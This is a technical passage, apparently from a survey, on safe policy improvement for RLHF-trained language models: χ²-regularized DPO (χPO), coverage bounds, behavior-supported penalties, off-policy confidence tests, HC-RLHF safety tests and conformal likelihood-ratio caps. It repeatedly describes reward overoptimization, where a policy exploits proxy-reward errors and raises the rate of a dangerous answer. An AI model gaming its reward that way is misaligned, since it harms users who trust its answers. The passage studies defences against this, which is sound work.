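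KL divergence can't replace coverage in this inequality. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.158 could come from an error of 5 on one response in a thousand, or 158 on one in a million. In the second case, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.27 nats from the reference could give the overrated responses 2.9% of the time, which would add 4.6 to the average error. A policy with a coverage coefficient of 5 could add at most 0.32.

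*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* bounds the reward error in terms of KL divergence, but the bound also depends on the average of exp(λ|e|) over the reference model's responses, where e is the reward error, for some positive λ. The largest errors dominate that average, and those are the errors a comparison dataset is least likely to include.

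### A one-line change to DPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turned this into a training method called χ²-preference optimization, or χPO. It adds a χ² term to the usual penalty, so the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\Big[\tfrac12\big(C(\pi)-1\big)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

DPO treats β log z as the reward that a policy implies for a response, where z is the likelihood ratio, and fits the policy so that these implied rewards predict people's choices. χPO replaces log z with

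$$\phi(z)=z+\log z$$

and clips very large differences in implied reward. The χ² term contributes the z. The logarithm is still needed because a pure χ² penalty can push a response's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the formula that connects rewards to policies.

The new term makes large likelihood ratios much harder to reach. Suppose β = 0.1 and the comparisons imply that one response's reward is 1 unit higher than that of another response whose ratio is 1. DPO raises the better response's ratio to about 22,000, and χPO raises it to 8.8. If rewards span a range R, no response becomes more than 1 + R/β times as likely as under the reference, compared with exp(R/β) under a KL penalty alone. This bound also limits how much more likely any rare harmful response can become, even if the reward model scores it highly.

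The next table applies both penalties to the three-response example. The reference model gives the dangerous answer 0.1% of the time and has an expected true reward of 0.85.

| β | Dangerous answer, KL | True reward, KL | Dangerous answer, χ² and KL | True reward, χ² and KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.87 | 0.2% | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 0.75 | 0.4% | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 80.1% | −1.41 | 0.7% | 0.92 |
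| 0.05 | 100% | −2.00 | 3.8% | 0.89 |
| 0.02 | 100% | −2.00 | 9.7% | 0.71 |

The combined penalty is stronger at any given β, so a fairer comparison uses the best β for each penalty. The KL penalty then reaches a true reward of 0.87 and the combined penalty reaches 0.94. The combined penalty can favor the good answer over the mediocre one without giving much probability to the dangerous one. It still fails if β is small enough, as the last row shows.

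### The loss relative to the reference

The reason for this behavior takes only a few lines to prove. The reference pays no penalty, so the optimal policy's proxy gain must at least cover its own penalty, which is at least β(C − 1)/2. Its reward error grows by at most σₑ√(C − 1). Writing x for √(C − 1),

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{\beta}{2}x^2-\sigma_e x\;\ge\;-\frac{\sigma_e^2}{2\beta}.$$

As the policy moves away from the reference, the penalty grows with the square of x, while the possible error grows only in proportion to x. A policy that scores higher than the reference on the objective can therefore lose at most σₑ²/(2β) in true reward, however far it is from the reference. In the example, this limit is 0.05 at β = 0.25, whereas the KL-penalized policy at the same β lost 2.26.

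The main theorem of Huang and colleagues extends this to a policy learned from n comparisons between pairs of the reference's own responses. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every comparison policy π′ at once,

$$V(\pi')-V(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;A\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi')}{n}}+\beta\,C(\pi')+\frac{A^2}{\beta n},\qquad A=R\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}}.$$

The symbol ≲ omits a constant factor, and |Π| is the number of policies that training could produce. A in the paper contains the range of the implied rewards, which is at best about twice R. The middle term is the drop in performance from restraining the policy, and the last is the drop that reward errors can cause.

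Now let π′ be the reference, whose coverage coefficient is 1. With β set to A/√n, all three terms equal A/√n, so

$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;V(\pi_{\text{ref}})-\zeta,\qquad \zeta\approx\frac{A}{\sqrt n}.$$

This has the form of a safe policy improvement guarantee, with a stated margin and confidence. The margin halves when the number of comparisons quadruples.

The theorem is useful because its guarantee holds relative to better policies as well as the reference, which a developer could match by not training at all. If some policy with a coverage coefficient of 4 is much better than the reference, χPO nearly matches that policy once there is enough data. This requires β to shrink as the data grow, and the χ² term keeps the loss relative to the reference small while β shrinks.

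### Why a KL penalty learns more slowly

Huang and colleagues constructed a problem in which DPO fails for every choice of β. In its simplest form, the problem has one prompt and four responses. The reference model gives a response with reward 0.5 half of the time, each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data, and a response with reward 0 the rest of the time. One rare response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. There is at least a 6% chance that neither appears in the data, and the fitted reward may then rank them in the wrong order.

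Under the KL penalty, the overrated response becomes more likely than the decent one when exp(1/(2β)) exceeds n, or equivalently when β is below 1/(2 log n). With n = 10,000 comparisons, this threshold is 0.054. At β = 0.01, DPO gives the worthless rare response practically all the probability and does worse than the reference model. χPO at the same β gives that response a probability of about 0.2%.

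DPO could avoid the trap with a β above the threshold, but the full construction adds a second prompt, on which the decent response is only slightly better than the others. A penalty that strong prevents DPO from learning the small difference, and its loss shrinks only as 1/log n, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving this loss requires squaring n, for example from 10,000 to 100 million, whereas χPO's loss halves when n rises from 10,000 to 40,000.

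The losses in this result are relative to a policy that always gives the decent response, so the result doesn't show that DPO must fall below the reference, and DPO doesn't when β is above the threshold. But DPO has no setting that is both safe and quick to learn. Adding a supervised loss on the reference's responses, a common remedy for overoptimization in DPO, fails on the same construction.

### Summarization results

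The experiments used a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, trained to summarize online posts. GPT-4o compared its summaries with those in the supervised dataset on 512 prompts, and the figures are averages over three training runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
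| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was far more robust to a weak penalty and long training. At its best setting it was no better than DPO within the margin of error, so a developer who can tune β and stop early would gain little. χPO also lost about eight points between the second and fourth passes at β = 0.05, which means that it reduced overoptimization without eliminating it.

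The trained version differed from the one in the theorem because large likelihood ratios made training unstable. The researchers raised z to a tuned power and tuned the weight of the logarithm for each setting. DPO had no comparable extra hyperparameters.

The table also compares each method's summaries with those in the dataset, not with the reference model's, so it doesn't show whether either method stayed above the reference model. Ackermann and colleagues' supervised Pythia model of the same size won only 17.8% of comparisons with dataset summaries, though under a different judge. If the reference model here performed similarly, χPO was well above it at every setting, and DPO was below it at β = 0.005.

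### How far the guarantee reaches

The constant A is enormous for a real language model. With a hidden factor of 1, a reward range of 1, a tolerated loss of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem would require about 130,000 comparisons if training could produce only a billion different policies. Counting every possible setting of a billion 16-bit weights as a separate policy raises the number to about 60 trillion. Like the bounds for SPIBB, which copies the baseline where data are scarce, the theorem explains why its method is sound but can't certify a particular model.

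The factor e^{2R} makes the reward range matter even more. With a range of 3 and a tolerated loss of a tenth of that range, the requirement grows nearly 3,000-fold. The factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model of human choice. When one response is much better than another, people choose it almost every time, so their choices contain little information about how much better it is.

The theorem also assumes that some policy in the class is exactly optimal for people's true rewards. Ackermann and colleagues' work on distribution shift studied reward models too simple to satisfy this kind of assumption. If the assumption fails, σₑ stops shrinking at some positive value, however many comparisons people supply. Since the possible loss is σₑ²/(2β), lowering β as the data grows would make the guarantee worse.

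People's preferences may not come from a reward. For example, people might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. For such preferences, Huang and colleagues consider the policy that does best against its strongest rival. They prove that no algorithm can reliably find a good approximation to this policy if the data are only guaranteed to cover that policy well. It is easier to tell whether a policy beats the reference, because the comparisons already involve the reference's responses, and the impossibility result doesn't rule this out.

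Like other safe policy improvement guarantees, this one holds only on average, in this case over prompts like those in the dataset. The fine-tuned model could still do much worse than the reference model on a small share of those prompts.

In the theorem, "true reward" means the reward implied by the labelers' choices. In the medical example, labelers who can't recognize a dangerous dose might prefer the long, confident answer. Its true reward in this sense is then 3, not −2, and a policy that always gives that answer satisfies the guarantee. A guarantee about harm would need comparisons by people who can recognize the harm, or a separate measure of it.

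### Penalizing only what the reward model has not seen

Coverage measures distance from the reference model, which is the right measure if the reward model was trained on the reference's responses. But some of the training responses often come from other models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* therefore introduces behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), which measures support by the reward model's training data.

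In BSPO, the reward model keeps its ability to predict the next token and is trained to do so on the responses in its training set. A token counts as unsupported if the model gives it zero probability at that point in the response. When the policy picks an unsupported token, BSPO replaces the estimated value of continuing from there with the lowest possible value. It doesn't change the values of supported tokens, so the policy can move far from the reference as long as it picks only supported tokens. A network never predicts a probability of exactly zero, so any practical version needs a small cutoff instead.

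The proxy reward model was more accurate on responses that contained only supported tokens. The researchers compared responses generated during training with the initial model's responses to the same prompts, and checked whether the proxy agreed with a larger gold model about which was better. It agreed 75.9% of the time for responses with only supported tokens and 58.1% for the rest, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

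BSPO also has a theorem, but it is weaker for this purpose. Each exact update raises the proxy reward used in training until the policy is the best one that uses only supported tokens. The proxy still gets about a quarter of supported comparisons wrong, so a rise in proxy reward doesn't guarantee a rise in true reward. SPIBB falls back on the baseline, whereas BSPO avoids all unsupported text, including text that the reference would have produced safely. An unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response.

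### Guarantees for tasks with many steps

For an agent that acts over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the χ² divergence to the occupancy measure, the distribution of situations and actions that a policy encounters. Their theorem replaces the size of the reward error with c, the correlation between proxy and true reward over the reference's behavior:

$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\;\ge\;\frac1c\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,(C-1)}\right).$$

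Each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the reference, and C is the coverage coefficient computed from the occupancy measures. The right side is zero for the reference, so a policy that maximizes it can't be worse than the reference. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy makes the right side positive. In the three-response example, where c is 0.79, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.02 at β = 1, and the actual gain is 0.03. At β = 0.5, it allows a loss of up to 0.11, and the actual loss is 0.10.

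The weak point is c, which a developer would have to estimate by having people judge a sample of the reference model's responses. In the example, a sample of 200 responses would contain no dangerous answer 82% of the time. The proxy and true rewards would then agree on every sampled response, so the estimated correlation would be 1 and the formula would set the penalty to zero. Any estimate of σₑ has the same problem. A guarantee based on average error under the reference model requires an accurate estimate of that average, including the contribution of the rarest and largest errors.

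Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments, using a second network to estimate how far the new policy's occupancy measure was from the reference's. The table shows each method's true reward at its best penalty weight, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
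| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The χ² penalty beat the reference in every task. In the chatbot task, where the two kinds of distribution coincide, the χ² penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was smaller than the variation between runs. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on situations alone did better still, at −10.24. Measuring situations as well as actions therefore accounts for much of the improvement in the longer tasks. The researchers chose the best weights using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have.

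### What pessimism can cost

A pessimistic method gives up improvements that are real but poorly supported. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* measured this effect with a small Qwen model, a proxy reward model and a separate gold model. The figures are average gains in gold reward over the initial policy, at each method's best checkpoint.

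| Method | Peak gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| Regret-robust training | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Ensemble that subtracts disagreement | 1.00 |
| BSPO | 0.96 |
| Ordinary robust training | 0.79 |

The standard algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and GRPO, ran here without a KL penalty. GRPO is a variant of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt. Ordinary robust training, which maximizes a policy's reward under the worst plausible reward function, achieved 38% less than GRPO. BSPO and the ensemble of reward models also peaked below both PPO and GRPO.

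These figures somewhat overstate the disadvantage of pessimism, because picking the best checkpoint by gold reward leaves out the standard algorithms' later decline, which pessimism is meant to prevent.

Ordinary robust training is so cautious because its worst case doesn't depend on how the proxy ranks responses. If the proxy's rewards for one prompt can be wrong by a total of δ, the training maximizes expected proxy reward minus δ times the probability of the most likely response. Suppose three responses have proxy rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and δ is 2. The best policy under this objective gives each response a third of the probability, even the one with a proxy reward of 0.

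The regret-robust method instead minimizes the largest possible regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy under the same plausible reward. In this example it gives the three responses 52%, 47% and 2% (rounded). The first two get similar shares because they are close competitors, while the third gets little because an error large enough to make it the best response is less of a threat. If the proxy ranks responses correctly, this method provably earns at least as much true reward as ordinary robust training.

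But its regret is relative to the best policy, not the reference, so a policy can have the lowest possible worst-case regret and still be worse than the reference under the true reward. The difference shows most clearly when the reward is very uncertain. As δ grows, the regret-robust policy approaches equal probabilities for all responses, which for a language model means random text, while a method whose lower bound is zero at the reference keeps the reference. Measuring regret against the reference would restore that zero bound, and the result would be Petrik and colleagues' criterion applied to uncertain rewards.

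## Testing a fine-tuned model against the reference before deployment

A developer can also train a model by any method, test it on labelled data, and deploy it only if it passes, keeping the reference model otherwise. The guarantee then comes from the test, so it doesn't depend on the penalty weight, the accuracy of the reward model, or how close training came to its optimum.

### Estimating a new policy's return from old data

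In medicine, a test usually has to use outcomes recorded under the old policy. Importance weighting makes this possible by counting each recorded outcome according to how much likelier the new policy makes it. If the baseline chooses a treatment 10% of the time and the new policy would choose it 30% of the time, each recorded outcome of that treatment counts three times. For a record with T steps, the weight is a product:

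$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The weighted average of the recorded returns correctly estimates the new policy's expected return on average, as long as the baseline gives some probability to everything the new policy might do. For a language model, the weight w is the probability of the whole response under the fine-tuned model divided by its probability under the reference model.

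A few very large weights can dominate the estimate. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) studied this in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, using 100,000 runs of a simulated task in which a weak car must build momentum to climb a hill. Each run lasted up to 20 steps and had a return between 0 and 1. A weighted return could have reached about 2.5 billion, but the largest that occurred was about 316. Because Hoeffding's inequality depends on the largest possible value, it gave a 95% lower bound of −5.8 million on the expected return, which can't be negative.

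Thomas and colleagues replaced every weighted return above a ceiling with the ceiling. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the reduced average is also a lower bound on the true return. With a ceiling of around 100, the bound rose to 0.154, close to the observed average of 0.191. A developer using this method to limit harm would have to compute a lower bound on the share of harmless responses, because capping the weighted values makes a direct estimate of harm too low.

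### Deploying only what passes

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turns such bounds into a rule for deployment. The user sets a required return and a tolerated probability of error, δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the data to find one candidate policy and tests it on the rest. If the lower bound on the candidate's return meets the requirement, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in place.

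The algorithm separates search from testing because every extra test is another chance to approve a bad policy. Testing two policies on the same data and deploying whichever passes can double the error probability. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's figure: over k rounds, the probability of at least one mistake can be as high as kδ, not 2δ. A developer who tests ten checkpoints at δ = 5% therefore has up to a 50% chance of approving at least one bad model. Testing each checkpoint at δ = 0.5% keeps that chance to at most 5%.

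On the hill-climbing task, the strictest version of the algorithm found safe improvements from 900 runs. It needed only 400 when it used cross-validation to decide how far a candidate could move from the original policy. A version that estimated uncertainty by resampling the data needed as few as 50, but its guarantee is only approximate. All versions approved policies below the required return less than 0.6% of the time, within the 5% allowed. The required return was an estimate of the original policy's return, and the guarantee doesn't cover the error in that estimate.

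Tests of this kind tend to reject large changes. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that tests using plain importance weighting could not accept policies that differed too much from the baseline, and that combining the weights with a learned estimate of returns allowed much larger improvements. For a comparison with SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues ran the method at confidence levels of 10% and even zero, which provide little or no guarantee.

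### Why the weights fail for long responses

The weight of a 1,000-token response is the product of 1,000 probability ratios, one per token. The variance of the weights under the reference model is the coverage coefficient minus one, so n labelled reference responses provide roughly as much information as n divided by that coefficient labelled responses from the new model. If the new model diverges from the reference by 0.01 nats at every token, each token multiplies the coefficient by about 1.02.

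| Response length | KL divergence (nats) | Coverage coefficient | What 10,000 reference responses are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1 | 7.2 | 1,400 responses |
| 500 tokens | 5 | 20,000 | Half a response |
| 1,000 tokens | 10 | 400 million | Almost nothing |

A typical 1,000-token response from the reference would have a weight of about 1/22,000. The estimate of the new model's rate of harm is correct on average only because of very rare responses with enormous weights. A sample that misses them will give an estimate near zero, whatever the true rate is.

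Other estimators generally have this problem too. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the squared error can grow as fast as 2^H over H steps. Even with the common remedy of dividing by the sum of the weights, it can take about 2^H records to reduce the error by a constant factor. Another remedy weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it, but Liu, Bacon and Brunskill found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) that this doesn't always reduce the variance. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), no method can avoid exponential growth in large state spaces without further assumptions. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) makes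 one such assumption, that similar situations have similar values, and obtains useful lower bounds from samples so small that the bound of Thomas and colleagues stays near zero.

Developers of language models can run the new model privately and have people label its responses before any user sees them, an option that doctors lack. The sample comes from the new policy itself, so it needs no importance weights. For an agent, this requires a test environment that behaves like the real one.

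### Limits on expected harm during training

A test is more useful if the model has already been trained to pass it. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses human comparisons to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. It maximizes expected reward while limiting both the expected cost and the KL divergence from the reference. It enforces the cost limit by adjusting a weight on the cost during training.

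*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the adjustable weight with a fixed-weight penalty on any expected cost above the limit. At the exact optimum, the excess is at most the range of the reward divided by the penalty's weight, because the penalty for a larger excess would outweigh any possible gain in reward. In practice, the researchers used a moderate weight without calculating the one the theorem requires.

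Both methods limit a learned cost, which can differ greatly from human judgment. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* compared cost model scores with expert reviews for 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model. Safe RLHF's cost model classed only 94 as safe, although the experts judged at least 714 to be safe. The paper's own cost model, trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels instead of comparisons, classed 786 as safe, but the experts judged 72 of those (about 9%) unsafe. A low average score from even the better cost model would therefore be weak evidence that harm is rare.

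### A held-out safety test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a final test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains a candidate on the others under a deliberately pessimistic limit:

$$\text{average cost}+K\times\text{standard deviation of cost}\;\le\;\tau.$$

The threshold τ is zero or lower. K depends on the required confidence and on the sizes of the training batch and the test set. Training checks the limit repeatedly on the same data, which makes a candidate look safer than it is, so K is enlarged to compensate.

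The finished candidate then answers the reserved prompts, and the cost model scores its m answers. HC-RLHF returns the candidate only if

$$\bar g+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\;\le\;0,$$

where ḡ is the average cost, s is its standard deviation and t comes from Student's t-distribution. With 4,000 answers, δ = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 5, the average cost has to be below about −0.10. If the test fails, HC-RLHF returns no solution, and the developer can go back to a base model. An unsafe candidate gets through only if the upper limit on its cost falls below its true average cost, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for 4,000 answers unless rare answers have extreme costs.

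The threshold of zero is a weakness because the cost model's zero point is arbitrary, as a reward model's is. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model only on comparisons of which response is more harmful, so a cost below zero doesn't mean that people would call the response safe. Safe RLHF also uses labels that separate safe responses from harmful ones, but HC-RLHF omits them. Comparing the candidate's average cost with the reference's would solve this problem. The test also limits only the average cost. If 99% of answers have a cost of −5 and 1% have a cost of 20, the average is −4.75, which passes easily.

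The experiments used three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini compared the Llama HC-RLHF model's answers to 100 new prompts with answers from the supervised model and the Safe RLHF model.

| HC-RLHF compared with | More helpful | Less helpful | More harmless | Less harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model (the reference) | 87% | 11% | 85% | 7% |
| Safe RLHF | 55% | 30% | 46% | 29% |

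The comparison with the supervised model is good evidence of an average improvement on the reference, but the evidence for the guarantee itself is weaker. In 30 trials with the smallest model, every candidate passed the test, and none exceeded the cost limit on a larger set of prompts. If the trials had been independent, this would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just within the 10% allowed, but they resampled the same data. Because every candidate passed, the trials also didn't show that the test can reject an unsafe one. In another experiment, with one run at each of five thresholds, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

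### Choosing a likelihood-ratio cap from the reference's data

A pass-or-fail test wastes a candidate that is excellent except for one dangerous habit. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, developed a way to deploy part of such a candidate's behavior. They cap the likelihood ratio at a number c and rescale the result so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi_c(y)=\frac{\min\{\pi(y),\;c\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\}}{\psi},$$

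where ψ is the sum of the capped probabilities. A very small c gives back the reference, and a very large one gives the new model. The user states a tolerated level of expected harm, α, and the procedure finds a suitable cap.

1. Collect responses from the reference and label the harm in each, up to a maximum of B.
2. Starting from a very small c, compute how much likelier the capped model makes each labelled response than the reference does. Use these ratios as importance weights to estimate the capped model's harm.
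3. Add one imaginary response that does the maximum harm and has the largest weight that any response could have.
4. Raise c until the estimate exceeds α, and keep the last value that passed.
5. To answer a user, draw a response y from the new model and accept it with probability min{1, c π_ref(y)/π(y)}. If it is rejected, draw again.

The cap prevents a few large weights from dominating the estimate. In the three-response example, training at β = 0.25 produced a model that gives the dangerous answer about 80% of the time. The next table shows what capping does to that model.

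| Policy | Dangerous answer | Expected true reward | Draws accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, no cap | 80.1% | −1.41 | 100% |
| c = 10 | 4.8% | 0.83 | 21% |
| c = 2 | 1.0% | 0.94 | 20% |
| c = 1 | 0.5% | 0.96 | 20% |
| Reference | 0.1% | 0.85 | – |

With a cap of 2, a disastrous model becomes better than the reference, but each answer takes about five draws. Rescaling the capped probabilities to sum to 1 weakens the cap. With a cap of 10, they sum to only 0.21 before rescaling, so the dangerous answer ends up 48 times as likely as under the reference.

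Suppose α is 1% and a developer labels 1,000 reference responses, none of them dangerous. Ordinary importance weighting would estimate zero harm for every c, but the imaginary response prevents this. At c = 2 its weight is about 10, so the estimate is about 10/1,000, or 1%, which is also the true rate. The developer can find that weight even though the dangerous answer never appears in the reference sample, because the new model gives it constantly. If the sample contained one dangerous answer, the estimate would double and the procedure would choose a cap of about 1.

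Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected harm is at most

$$\alpha+\max\{\alpha,\;B-\alpha\}\,\epsilon,$$

if the reference's own expected harm is at most α. Here ε measures stability: the average proportion by which the chosen cap changes when one labelled response replaces another. The extra term can be much larger than α. With α = 1%, B = 1 and ε = 5%, the bound is about 6%. The theorem also requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

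Only one experiment applied the cap to a language model. The model had 14 million parameters and proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a synthetic imitation of protein design. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules. The procedure limited this share, and tolerances above 60% led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In another experiment, which chose training examples for three prediction tasks, the procedure held violations to a tolerance of 20%. A test on medical questions filtered doubtful claims out of GPT-3.5's answers without using the cap.

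Long responses and low tolerances would make testing much harder. If the log ratios of the model that diverges by 10 nats over 1,000 tokens are roughly normally distributed, a cap of 10 would accept about 7% of its responses, so each answer would take about 14 full drafts. The largest weight would be about 140. At a tolerance of 0.1%, the imaginary response alone would require about 140,000 labelled reference responses, even if none of them were harmful.

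### What each test certifies

| Method | Required level | What it measures | Form of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence policy improvement | A fixed return, often an estimate of the baseline's | Observed reward | Holds with probability 1 − δ |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | A fixed cost | Learned cost | Holds at the exact optimum of training |
| HC-RLHF | A fixed cost | Learned cost | Holds with probability 1 − δ |
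| Conformal policy control | A fixed level of harm | Labelled harm, which people can judge | Holds on average over samples of labelled data |
| Direct comparison with the reference | The reference's measured rate of harm | Labelled harm, which people can judge | Holds with probability 1 − δ |

Conformal policy control's guarantee is weaker than HC-RLHF's in one respect. It holds only on average over possible sets of labelled responses, so an unlucky set can still lead to a cap that is too high.

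Every guarantee in the table applies to an average over prompts. A developer worried about a particular group of users can test on that group's prompts separately, but each extra test needs its own sample and a share of δ. The guarantees also assume that the prompts in use resemble those in the test. Conformal policy control corrects for changes in how the model responds, but not for changes in what users ask. Chittepu and colleagues note that after deployment, harmful requests may become more common or users may reword them to avoid detection.

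The required level also determines whether falling back to the reference is safe. In HC-RLHF's theorem, returning "no solution" is safe by definition, but the model the developer falls back to may exceed the cost limit. If the test instead compares the candidate directly with the reference, falling back is safe because the reference can't be worse than itself. The only bad outcome is then that a model worse than the reference by more than the margin passes the test, which happens with probability at most δ. This procedure therefore satisfies the definition of safe policy improvement for whatever the labels measure, even if the candidate was trained without a KL penalty.

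### How many labelled responses a comparison takes

Suppose the reference gives a harmful response 0.1% of the time, and a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that the new model's rate is at most 0.1 percentage points higher. People label n responses from each model and find harmful shares of p̂ for the reference and q̂ for the new model. The new model passes if

$$\hat q-\hat p+1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n}}\;\le\;0.001.$$

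If both shares turn out to be 0.1%, the square root must be at most 0.00061, which requires about 5,400 labelled responses from each model. Each sample then contains only five or six harmful responses, so the formula is only approximate and a careful developer would use an exact test.

Even when the two models have the same true rate, their observed shares can differ by chance. The new model's share will be higher in about half of those cases, and a sample of 5,400 will then usually be too small for it to pass. To give an equally safe model an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs about 12,400 responses from each model.

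Labeling errors further increase the number of responses needed. If labelers wrongly mark 1% of harmless responses as harmful, both observed rates rise to about 1.1%, and testing for the same margin requires about 59,000 responses from each model. Missing harmful responses is worse, because it makes the test easier to pass.

The test is practical for moderately rare harms, but the number of responses it needs is inversely proportional to the harm's rate. Showing that a one-in-a-million harm has at most doubled takes about 5.4 million labelled responses from each model. With only 5,400, the new model's sample would contain no example of the harm 58% of the time, even if fine-tuning had made it 100 times as common. A margin of 0.1 percentage points would permit a thousandfold increase in the harm's rate.

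Developers can look for such harms with prompts designed to provoke them. On the benchmark where the direct version of OLMo 3 gave unsafe answers 3% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, about 1,600 responses from each model would give a margin of one percentage point. The result would apply to prompts like those in the benchmark, so developers would need to know how often users send such prompts to estimate the rate of unsafe answers in ordinary use. The benchmark also can't reveal harms that its designers didn't think to include.
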